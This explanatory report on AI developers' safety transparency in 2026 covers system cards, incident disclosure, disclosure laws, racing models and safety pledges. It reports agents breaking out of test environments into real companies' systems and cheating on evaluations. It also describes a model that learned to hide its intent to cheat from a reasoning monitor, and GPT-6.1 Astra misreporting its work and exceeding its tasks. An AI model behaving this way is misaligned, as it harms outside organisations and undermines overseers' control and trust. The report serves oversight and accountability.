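Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four got lower grades, one got a higher grade and three stayed the same. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, so this comparison is more reliable than the one between the last two transparency indices. The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, could still have lowered some grades.

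Companies have been more willing to cooperate with this index. Five answered its survey for the December 2025 edition, and *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that this was the first time so many leading companies had done so. Five answered again in 2026, including Anthropic, which hadn't prepared a report for the latest transparency index.

The grades depend heavily on judgment. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. The institute also campaigns on AI policy. Companies get credit on one indicator for answering the institute's survey, and on another for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the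 scores don't certify how safely a model works in practice.

The experts could also judge only evidence available up to June 3, 2026. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies' systems during tests in May, but the public didn't learn this until September, so Google's C grade doesn't reflect it.

Independent tests avoid some of these problems. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that compares how released models behave. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a better score 0.8% of the time, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other Google models were the hardest to manipulate with instructions hidden in a document, so a single safety grade for a developer can hide large differences between its models. Gray Swan can test released models without the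 developer's permission, but it can't test models that developers use only internally. It developed 12 new tests with Nvidia, which also makes models, but says it controls its own findings.

### Missing and late system cards

A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The one OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023 described how the model could help people do harm. But in the accompanying report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, design, training data and computing power, citing both competition and safety. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) uses OpenAI to illustrate that the industry was becoming less transparent.

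Several later cards came out well after their models:

- OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, and its system card on August 8, 87 days later.
- Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 25, 2025, but published its first, short model card on April 16. Google had called the early version experimental.
- xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and its model card on August 20, six weeks later.

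OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 because it didn't consider it a frontier model. Labels such as "experimental" and "not frontier" let a developer decide when its own reporting practice applies. A better test of whether a model should have a report is whether people outside the company can use it.

Delays this long matter because models become outdated quickly. A card published after 87 days is too late to help anyone who chose the model in its first weeks.

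The model card for DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, mentioned no pre-release safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that the company may have run such tests without publishing them, but outsiders couldn't know. Anyone could download the model and remove its safeguards, and DeepSeek couldn't recall the copies. The article says that V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but that there was still no excuse for skipping the tests, since a later model might be dangerous.

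A sentence confirming that DeepSeek had tested the model would have taken almost no effort and given rivals no technical help, so the burden of disclosure can't explain its absence. DeepSeek may have skipped the tests, disliked the results or believed that its users didn't care. The last of these would be a failure of demand, which a better-designed card wouldn't fix. Transformer adds that the silence also harmed others by strengthening the argument that American companies might as well cut corners.

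Recent releases by the largest developers look better. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 with a safety report that Zvi calls robust in *AI #190*. In November, Zvi's *AI #195* mentions a system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Reputation may have produced this improvement, but a California law that has required such reports since January 2026 could equally be responsible.

Cards vary in quality, so a journalist comparing two should check whether the tests used the version that customers received, whether the developer reports tests that went badly, and whether outsiders took part. It also helps to compare each card with the developer's previous one. If a developer drops a test just as models are getting better at the task, it should have to say why.

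### How long developers wait to report an incident

Before a developer can publicly disclose an event, it has to discover what happened and then decide to tell people. A long delay before discovery suggests poor monitoring, while a long delay between discovery and disclosure suggests reluctance.

Google's three breaches happened in May 2026, during security tests by an outside company, Irregular. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular told the affected developers in late July. Google confirmed the breaches on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. The public therefore learned of the breaches about four months after they happened and roughly seven weeks after Google did.

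Google had told the three companies and notified the authorities, according to The Business Times. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. The model had stopped by itself in all three cases. This is a reasonable argument about how serious the breaches were. But Google was judging its own conduct, and other developers and their testers could have learned from the breaches.

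Anthropic is a useful comparison because its models also broke into real companies during tests by the same firm. Its earliest cases dated from April, and it published its account on July 30, as Anadolu Agency reported at the time. That was at least three months after the earliest cases, a delay not much shorter than Google's, but within days of Irregular's notice. Meta gave its account in August, according to Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

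Under the Grossman–Milgrom argument, the developer with the best news should disclose first. Google disclosed last, even though its news was milder than Anthropic's, since ETV Bharat reports that Claude carried on after it realised it was inside real companies' systems. This is probably because outsiders didn't know Google had anything to disclose. Before September 18, they couldn't distinguish it from a developer whose models hadn't broken into any systems.

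Developers explain a failure publicly sooner when customers can see it. OpenAI published a detailed explanation of GPT-4o's flattery on May 2, 2025, a week after the faulty update. Millions of people were using the model, so OpenAI could not have hidden the problem by staying silent. A fair comparison between developers should therefore use failures that were equally hard for outsiders to detect.

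For OpenAI's access to an Australian government portal in June 2026, the date the Australian government found out also matters, because a government that hears early can secure its portal even if the public is told later. An investigator should ask for the dates of the event, its discovery, the notice to those affected and the public account. A developer that gives only the date of the public account may be hiding a long delay.

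### What disclosure laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a report on each new model, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Covered developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

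The definition of such an incident is narrow. It includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. A model that guesses a stranger's password during a test doesn't clearly fit any of these. Even if it did, the developer would have to report it to a state office, not to the public. The largest developers also send the state a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments every three months, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes these summaries as confidential. Mondaq also notes that the law doesn't define "discover", although the reporting deadline starts at discovery.

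The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine alone is unlikely to change a large developer's plans. A public finding that the developer had misled the state could cost much more.

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Its main requirements don't take effect until January 1, 2027, so the state hasn't been able to enforce them yet.

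In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025. They must also prepare technical documents for regulators and for businesses that build on their models. Developers of the most powerful models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be about $2.4 billion for a company with annual revenue of $81 billion, which was Anthropic's rate at the end of October.

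No developer appears to have been fined under SB 53 or the European rules for general-purpose models by early December 2026. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in February that it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The absence of fines could mean that developers are complying or that regulators haven't caught those that aren't. Regulators would have to publish how many reports they received and how many they checked before anyone could tell which.

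An earlier California bill would have required outside audits, but SB 53 doesn't, so regulators must rely heavily on developers' own accounts. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force, which oversees advanced AI, has since given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors.

### When developers can't see the problem either

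Disclosure laws can't make a model's inner workings understandable, but it helps somewhat that many recent models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. If a model that is supposed to repair a program writes that it will change the test instead, a person or a second model can catch it.

Baker and colleagues (2025), a team led by OpenAI researchers, found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning caught far more cheating on programming tasks than one with access only to its actions. They then trained a model to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote down its intention to do so.

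The written reasoning isn't a complete record even without such training. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average. Clean reasoning therefore doesn't prove that there is no problem, though alarming reasoning is still good evidence of one.

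Commercial pressure could make a model's written reasoning less useful as a safeguard. Customers may prefer reasoning that looks tidy and polite, which gives developers a reason to train models to write that way. A developer could also save time and computing power if its model reasoned in a compressed form that people can't read. Rivals that kept their models' reasoning readable would then be slower or more expensive, so competition could push them to give up readable reasoning too.

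Developers also hide their models' reasoning from customers. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one factor. Rivals can use a model's full reasoning to train their own models. OpenAI could still monitor the original text, but outsiders couldn't check how well it did so.

GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests doesn't show whether the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models is still useful for oversight. The rate measures only behaviour, and a model could behave well because it recognised the test. Readers also need to know whether OpenAI trained the model on how its reasoning looked, how often monitors caught planted misbehaviour, and whether either changed from the previous model. The Future of Life Institute's experts raise the broader objection that "detection is not prevention".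 A developer that finds a dangerous plan in a model's reasoning still needs the time and authority to stop it.

### When secrecy is justified

Openness can do harm. Technical details can help a rival catch up, and the racing models described earlier suggest that a closer race may be more dangerous. Criminals can also use some disclosures directly. But these objections apply much more to some kinds of information than to others.

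| Information | Could it help rivals? | Could it help people do harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and methods | Yes | Indirectly, by making powerful models easier to build |
| The model itself, free to download | Yes | Yes, because users can remove its safeguards |
| Detailed results of weapons tests and known gaps in safeguards | A little | Yes |
| Which tests the developer ran, when and with whom | Very little | Very little |
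| The date and consequences of an incident | Very little | Very little, once the developer has fixed the weakness |

Secrecy about the last two rows is hard to justify on either ground, and legislators could require developers to disclose this information without settling the argument about the rest. Developers can disclose some information even about their security measures. Wan and colleagues found that eight of 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

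Developers can give the more sensitive details to a regulator or an auditor who keeps them confidential. This reduces the risk from rivals and criminals, but the public has to trust the regulator or auditor. An auditor whom the developer pays and can replace has a reason to be lenient, so an investor should ask who chose the auditor and whether the auditor can publish a critical conclusion without the developer's permission.

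## How to tell a premature release from a timely one

A release is premature only if a later date would have been better, since waiting has drawbacks too. Even complete information about a model's tests therefore isn't enough to show whether its developer tested for long enough. One standard for the best date is when rival developers would release their models if they decided together to maximize their combined profit. The other is the date that would be best for everyone, including users and outsiders.

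### A worked example

Suppose a developer could spend another month testing a finished model. The extra testing would reduce expected harm by 20, and the developer would otherwise bear 4 of that through lawsuits and lost reputation. Users would lose 5 by getting the model later. The developer would lose 2 by waiting if it had no rivals, but 10 if a rival might launch first.

- **Society gains by waiting.** The month prevents 20 of harm and costs 7, of which users bear 5 and the developer 2. The other 8 that a racing developer would lose goes to its rival, so it isn't a loss to society.
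- **A developer without rivals waits**, because it saves 4 and loses 2.
- **A developer in a race releases**, because waiting would save it 4 and cost it 10.

Two racing developers that could make a binding agreement would both wait, because neither would then lose customers to the other. An immediate release is therefore premature by both standards. But this depends on how much harm the month would prevent. If the developer always bears a fifth of the harm, waiting is worthwhile above these levels:

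| Who decides | Harm that a month's wait must prevent |
|---|---|
| Someone acting for society | More than 7 |
| Developers deciding together | More than 10 |
| A developer in a race | More than 50 |

If the month would prevent only 8, society would gain by waiting, but the developers would release even if they decided together. The externality, not competition, would then cause the premature release, so an agreement between the developers wouldn't help. If the month would prevent only 6, the model should go out at once.

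Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but a board member can ask how many serious faults testers found each week. If they found nine, then five, then two, then none, another week would probably reveal little. If they were still finding five a week when the developer released the model, the release was probably premature. The count can be misleading because it also falls when testers run out of ideas or move to another project.

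The outcome of a release is weaker evidence of whether it was premature. A model with a 10% chance of causing a serious accident will usually cause none, even if just one more week of testing would have removed the danger.

### Why rivals may release too early or wait too long

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study this choice with a mathematical model. Two identical developers each have a finished system and can release it in the first of two periods, in the second, or never. The model has these rules:

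- Each system is either safe or unsafe, and its developer doesn't know which. A safe system earns 1 in each period if its developer has the market to itself. An unsafe one harms society and makes its developer pay for part of the harm.
- A developer that releases in the first period learns for certain whether its system is safe. If it isn't, the developer withdraws it and the harm stops.
- A developer that waits can test its system in private. The test never rejects a safe system, but it may miss an unsafe one.
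- Developers that release together split the market, so each earns half as much from a safe system and pays half as much for an unsafe one.
- A developer that releases a safe system first keeps more than half of the market after its rival arrives. This is the *first-mover advantage*. It can come from data about users, from using the developer's own models to speed up research, or from the cost to customers of switching.
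- The two systems may be similar, so that if one is unsafe, the other probably is too.

Some illustrative numbers, which are not from the paper, show how a race can start. Suppose each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe, an unsafe system costs a lone developer 5, and the first mover keeps 80% of the market. Suppose also that tests catch every unsafe system and that the two systems are so alike that either both are safe or neither is. Releasing early then loses 0.2 on average in the first period, because the developer has an 80% chance of earning 1 and a 20% chance of paying 5. Over both periods, one developer can expect to earn:

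| | If its rival releases early | If its rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| By releasing early | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| By waiting | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Each developer earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. So both release early and earn 0.30 each, although each would have earned 0.40 if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

Similar technology makes such a race more likely. The first mover's larger share matters only if both developers have safe systems to sell, which happens 80% of the time when the systems are alike but only 64% of the time when they are unrelated. With unrelated systems, a developer that expects its rival to wait will also wait, because releasing early would lose it 0.2 at first and gain it only 0.19 in later sales. If it expects its rival to release, it will release too, because the two would split the early loss and it would lose only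 0.1. Choi and colleagues attribute this outcome to "fear of missing out". A false rumour about a rival's launch could therefore lead both developers to release early when neither wanted to. If the first mover kept only 60% of the market, both would wait whatever they expected of each other.

The model can also produce the opposite problem, in which developers wait to learn from each other's releases. Suppose the systems are alike, the first mover keeps only 55% of the market, and tests catch 85% of unsafe systems. An early release then shows the rival for certain whether its own system is safe. If only one developer releases early, it earns 0.24 and its rival earns 0.36, so each wants the other to go first. Both wait and earn 0.26 each, although each would have earned 0.30 if both had released early.

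This delay hurts the developers' profits but may be good for everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that if a disaster would do enough harm to society, and the two periods matter about equally, the best outcome is for neither developer to release early. In that case, developers that wait only to learn from a rival's mistakes could still release at the right time.

For a given first-mover advantage, developers can go from racing to waiting too long as their systems become more likely to be unsafe. At still higher risk, no developer would release early, with or without competition. Better testing gives each developer more reason to wait, but it also makes waiting the best joint choice in more cases. More of the remaining early releases therefore count as racing, so racing doesn't decline steadily as testing improves.

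The paper also calculates how much of the harm a developer without rivals should pay for so that it releases when society would want it to. The developer should pay the total harm divided by 1 + C, where C is what users gain for each unit of profit. If users gain 3 units, for example, it should pay for a quarter of the harm, because it receives only a quarter of the benefit. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would wait too long. Rivals may still race under this rule, since each can take customers from the other.

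Choi and colleagues assume that no harm occurs before release and that a developer can withdraw an unsafe system before it does more harm. But a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. They also leave out how much each developer spends on safety.

### How long developers test their models

In April 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, citing the Financial Times, reported that evaluators had six months to test OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 but only days to test newer models. One tester called the change "reckless". OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, through automated tools and tests of near-final models.

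Both sides could be right. Automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, and an update to a familiar model may need less testing than GPT-4, which was a large step beyond its predecessor. But a test of a near-final model can miss faults that the last changes introduce, and automated tests mainly cover problems that somebody has already thought of. According to City AM, some researchers at OpenAI complained that the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. If they were right, OpenAI had cut work that few customers would miss, as the racing models predict.

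For the models of 2026, developers have mostly published the dates on which people got access, not the number of days that testers had. These dates show only how long each developer limited access after it announced a model:

| Model | First outside access | Wider access | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | April 7 | June 9, as the similar Fable 5 | 63 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Planned for "the coming days" | Days |
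| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | September 30 | October 13 | 13 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | At launch, for paying users | None |

OpenAI's schedule leaves little time for long, consecutive tests. OpenAI's release list dates GPT-6 Sol to September 22 and GPT-6.1 Sol to a week later. Unless GPT-6.1 Sol had been ready since March, testers had less time with it than the six months reported for GPT-4.

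GPT-6.2 Astra shows why a short gap between releases doesn't prove that the later one was premature. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model's cyber risk "critical" and that it was the company's first public model rated "high" for speeding up AI development. These ratings are a reason for longer testing. But OpenAI also expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. The company had already sold a similar model, GPT-6 Astra, for about ten weeks and could have learned from how people used it.

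It would be better to compare two models with similar new abilities by how many hours people and machines spent testing for each risk, whether the tests covered the final version, and what the developer changed as a result. Hours alone can mislead, because a short test that finds a serious fault may be more useful than a long one that changes nothing.

### Three models that developers held back

Developers sometimes delay a release or limit who can use a model. Each of the following cases has a safety explanation, but other motives could have led to the same decision.

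Anthropic said in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in software and turn them into working attacks with little human guidance. It gave the model to selected organisations, about 150 of them according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That would be a large loss, though the estimate is Amodei's own.

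R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* suggests that Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Three days before the announcement, the company stopped subscribers from using their plans with some outside agent software. Its Claude website had been available 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days, meaning it was offline for about 27 hours.

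The public release in June supports both explanations. According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, Fable 5 came with filters that pass sensitive questions about biology, chemistry and computer security to a weaker model, so Anthropic had added protection for outsiders. But subscription plans included Fable 5 only until June 22, and Anthropic said it would restore it when it had enough capacity. Publicity is another possible motive, since calling a model too dangerous to sell makes it sound impressive. Tech Trenches notes that many of Anthropic's warnings came close to a product launch or a financing event, but admits that it can't prove anyone planned this.

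The restriction was also imperfect. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement. Limiting access to 150 organisations makes misuse less likely, but everyone else's safety still depends on the controls on those organisations' accounts.

Google first offered Gemini 4 Argon to vetted cyber defenders (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). The company said that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach" and that it would use testers' feedback to improve the safeguards (BOL News, *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*). Google was also taking part in a voluntary US government process for access to powerful models before release, which may have affected the timing.

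Google appears to have lost little by waiting, since *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced wider access less than two weeks later. Google also chose the date of the announcement that started the delay, and any developer can make an ordinary launch look cautious by announcing it early. Scarce computing power could again have played a part, because free users still had no access after the wider release, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. This is weak evidence of a shortage, though, because charging for the best model is also a normal way to make money. A list of the safeguards that Google changed during the delay would be stronger evidence of caution.

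OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on September 28 that it would not. The model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond its authorised tasks, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report didn't identify the two evaluations.

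OpenAI cancelled a planned product the day before its developer conference, but it still had others to sell. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI described as nearly as capable as Astra at a fifth of the price, came out the next day. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed seven weeks after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The cancellation therefore probably lost OpenAI some weeks of sales from an improved model, but not its best product.

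Customers would have noticed these faults. A business can't easily delegate work to an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI was also under scrutiny after its models' break-ins that summer, so another failure could have been damaging. The decision supports the claim that markets reward safety that buyers can see, but it is weaker evidence of whether OpenAI would give up sales to protect strangers. Mythos is a better test of whether a company would do that, because its ability to attack software mainly threatened people who weren't Anthropic's customers.

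### What happened during tests in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test reached real computer systems when they should have stayed within a controlled environment. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main ones:

| Developer | What its models broke into | Date of the developer's account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | July 21 |
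| Anthropic | Three organisations | July 30 |
| Meta | One company | August 5 |
| Google | Three companies | September 18 |

Rai adds that an experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system's database. In late September, the research lab Transluce reported that agents had tried to break into a Canadian government website. The agents behaved similarly to OpenAI's, but Transluce didn't confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

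The four incidents in the table happened during tests of the models' hacking abilities, so the harm didn't depend on whether customers could buy the models. Meta blamed a configuration error that gave its model internet access during a test by Irregular, which also ran Anthropic's and Google's tests. Choi and colleagues worry that similar technology could make rivals' systems fail together. Sharing a tester can do the same, because one mistake in the tester's setup can affect several developers.

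Longer testing can add to this kind of danger. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, or one affected organisation per 47,000 runs. At that rate, a million runs would affect about 21 organisations. More testing makes a release safer only if the tests can't reach outsiders.

OpenAI learned something from its incident. For *GPT-6 Astra*, it built a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, compared with none for GPT-6 Astra. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the test and used the result to promote the model.

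### Why release dates miss internal use

A developer can use a model internally for months before selling it. Staff may let it write software, run experiments or help build its successor, and it can harm outsiders if it has access to the internet or to important systems. Release dates alone would make such a developer look cautious even if it had given the model wide access.

Developers have a strong incentive to use unreleased models internally. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI, according to Tech Trenches. A developer that withholds a model from customers therefore loses revenue but can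 still use the model to get ahead of its rivals.

Google's staff also evidently used Argon before most customers could. When Google opened the model to paying customers, it said Argon had already helped raise the amount of code that AI agents submitted inside the company by more than 35%.

Standards for internal use may also be lower. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A lower internal standard makes sense for faults that only affect customers, but less sense for a model that might break into other companies' computers, because keeping it off the market doesn't make those companies safer. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept it from customers, but doesn't show whether OpenAI's own staff stopped using it.

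Anthropic has promised to limit its internal use of a new model by waiting 14 days before the model helps build the next one. But Tech Trenches points out that the promise exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and that Anthropic decides which projects qualify. An exempt project could still expose outsiders to harm if the model had access to their systems.

An investigator should ask when the developer finished training a model, when staff first used it for real work, when selected outsiders got access and when it went on general sale, and, for each stage, what the model could access and who could stop it. If the developer adds its main safeguards only just before general sale, even a long delay leaves outsiders exposed to the model's risks during the months of internal use.

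## How to test a developer's safety commitment

Outsiders can't watch how a developer uses its unreleased models, so they often have only its promises to go on. Five tests help to show what a promise is worth:

1. **Is it specific?** A developer can hardly break a promise to test its models carefully, but it can break a promise to test each one for 30 days.
2. **Does it bind when rivals don't follow?** A promise that lapses when a rival cuts corners will lapse just when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.
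3. **What does keeping it cost?** If the developer would have done the same thing anyway, the promise says little about what it will do when safety and revenue conflict.
4. **Can outsiders see a breach?** If they can't, the promise depends on the developer's conscience and on staff who are willing to speak out.
5. **Who may change it?** A chief executive can rewrite a company policy more easily than a contract or a law.

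These tests show how far others can rely on a promise before they know whether the developer will keep it, but not whether the promise is worth making. For example, a binding promise to publish monthly electricity bills would be specific and easy to check but wouldn't make anyone safer.

Two promises from November 30, 2026, fail the first test. OpenAI's leaders wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than lose control of it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that this promise came with no numerical threshold, timeline or means of enforcement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believes Anthropic can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Neither company said what evidence would change its mind.

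### Why a promise that is free to break changes little

The small race model shows why the penalty for breaking a promise matters. With two firms and L at zero, each firm puts a third of its resources into speed, and the winner's system has a 33% chance of failure. Suppose one firm promises to put in only 10%. If its rival believes this, the rival does best by cutting its share to 23%, because it can now win most of the time with a safer system. The overall risk of failure falls to 19%.

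But once the rival has slowed down, the first firm would do best to raise its share to 30%. It would expect to earn 0.39 by breaking its promise, compared with 0.27 by keeping it. The rival can work this out, so if breaking the promise costs nothing, the rival will ignore it and both firms will stay at a third, as they would without the promise. Breaking the promise would have to cost more than about 0.12 before the rival could rely on it.

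The firm might not want to make such a binding promise, since it would expect 0.33 without one. It could gain slightly from a milder promise. If it bound itself to 28%, the rival would cut its share to 32%, and the firm would earn slightly more than 0.33, but the risk of failure would fall only to 30%. In this model, a firm loses by binding itself to a lot of caution unless its rival does the same.

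A developer that breaks a safety promise usually risks losing staff or customers. The risk depends on whether people notice and whether they care more about the promise than about the next model.

A promise to slow down only if rivals make the same promise can still be useful. If every developer made it and could check the others, none would have to slow down while its rivals raced ahead. Anthropic made a pledge of this kind in June 2026. Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival would always refuse, and that is a fair description of what the pledge does without matching pledges from other developers.

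### OpenAI's promises

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, because it feared that a late race would leave no time for safety precautions. OpenAI could lose most of its business by keeping this promise. But OpenAI decides whether a rival has the right values, cares enough about safety and is close enough to success. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. If Anthropic believed that it met every condition, OpenAI could disagree and keep competing without breaking its promise.

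OpenAI's 2023 pledge was more specific. It committed 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to alignment, regardless of what rivals did. But OpenAI could spread this over four years. If the pledge came to 20 units of computing power, OpenAI could have provided one in the first year and still claimed that the other 19 would follow. Outsiders had no figures to check, so they learned of the shortage only from Leike and from leaks. OpenAI then broke up the team, saying that it would integrate the work into its wider research. This makes the promised share even harder to measure, though it might be a sensible way to organize research.

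In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities. The company wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argued that such a release could raise the risk for everyone and limit what its own safeguards could achieve. It promised to confirm that the danger had changed, announce any adjustment, avoid meaningfully adding to the overall risk and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

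This argument is strongest for misuse. If anyone can download a rival's model that explains how to make a weapon, OpenAI protects few people by refusing to explain it. The argument is much weaker for accidents, because a second model that breaks into other companies' systems adds to the damage done by the first. The promise to stay more protective than the rival also lets the least careful developer set the minimum. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 80 out of 100 and the rival's scored 20, OpenAI could cut its own to 21 and still keep that promise, although the condition about overall risk might prevent the cut.

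### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels and requires stronger safeguards at each higher level. When it announced the policy, Anthropic said it would be required to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. This commitment was more demanding than most safety promises because it covered training as well as release. It also applied regardless of what rivals did, except in an extreme emergency.

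Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company hadn't met the original promise, which called for both capability thresholds and tests that would give early warning of the next level. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy contained thresholds for ASL-4, but Obsolete found no detailed warning tests. The company's main list of revisions didn't mention dropping the promise, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

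Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that research on AI risk could take decades to mature, so companies should publish rough commitments now and revise them often as they learn. He is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company. He suggests that critics should worry less about missing rigor and more about how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions they list.

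If companies can revise their promises, outsiders need a way to tell whether a company has learned something or is backing away from its commitment. They can check whether it changed a rule before or after it knew the rule would be burdensome. Anthropic's October 2024 revision came seven months before Opus 4, so it wasn't a last-minute attempt to avoid the old rule, although the company may already have expected such a model. Outsiders can also check whether the new rule protects people at least as well as the old one.

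The October 2024 revision also weakened the policy on the second test by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, went much further. Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors pressed ahead.

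Tan's model rests on the same reasoning. But the change removes the promise when competition is strongest. Amodei says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months isn't a significant lead, Anthropic will rarely have to pause. In return, Version 3.0 made the company more open by adding public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

| Promise | Is it specific? | Does it bind if rivals don't follow? | What does keeping it cost? | Can outsiders see a breach? |
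|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter clause, 2018 | Partly | Yes | Potentially most of the business | Hardly |
| OpenAI's computing pledge, 2023 | On the amount, not the timing | Yes | A fifth of the computing power secured by July 2023 | Only through leaks |
| OpenAI's framework clause, 2025 | Partly | No | Little, once a rival has lowered the standard | Partly, since OpenAI must announce any change |
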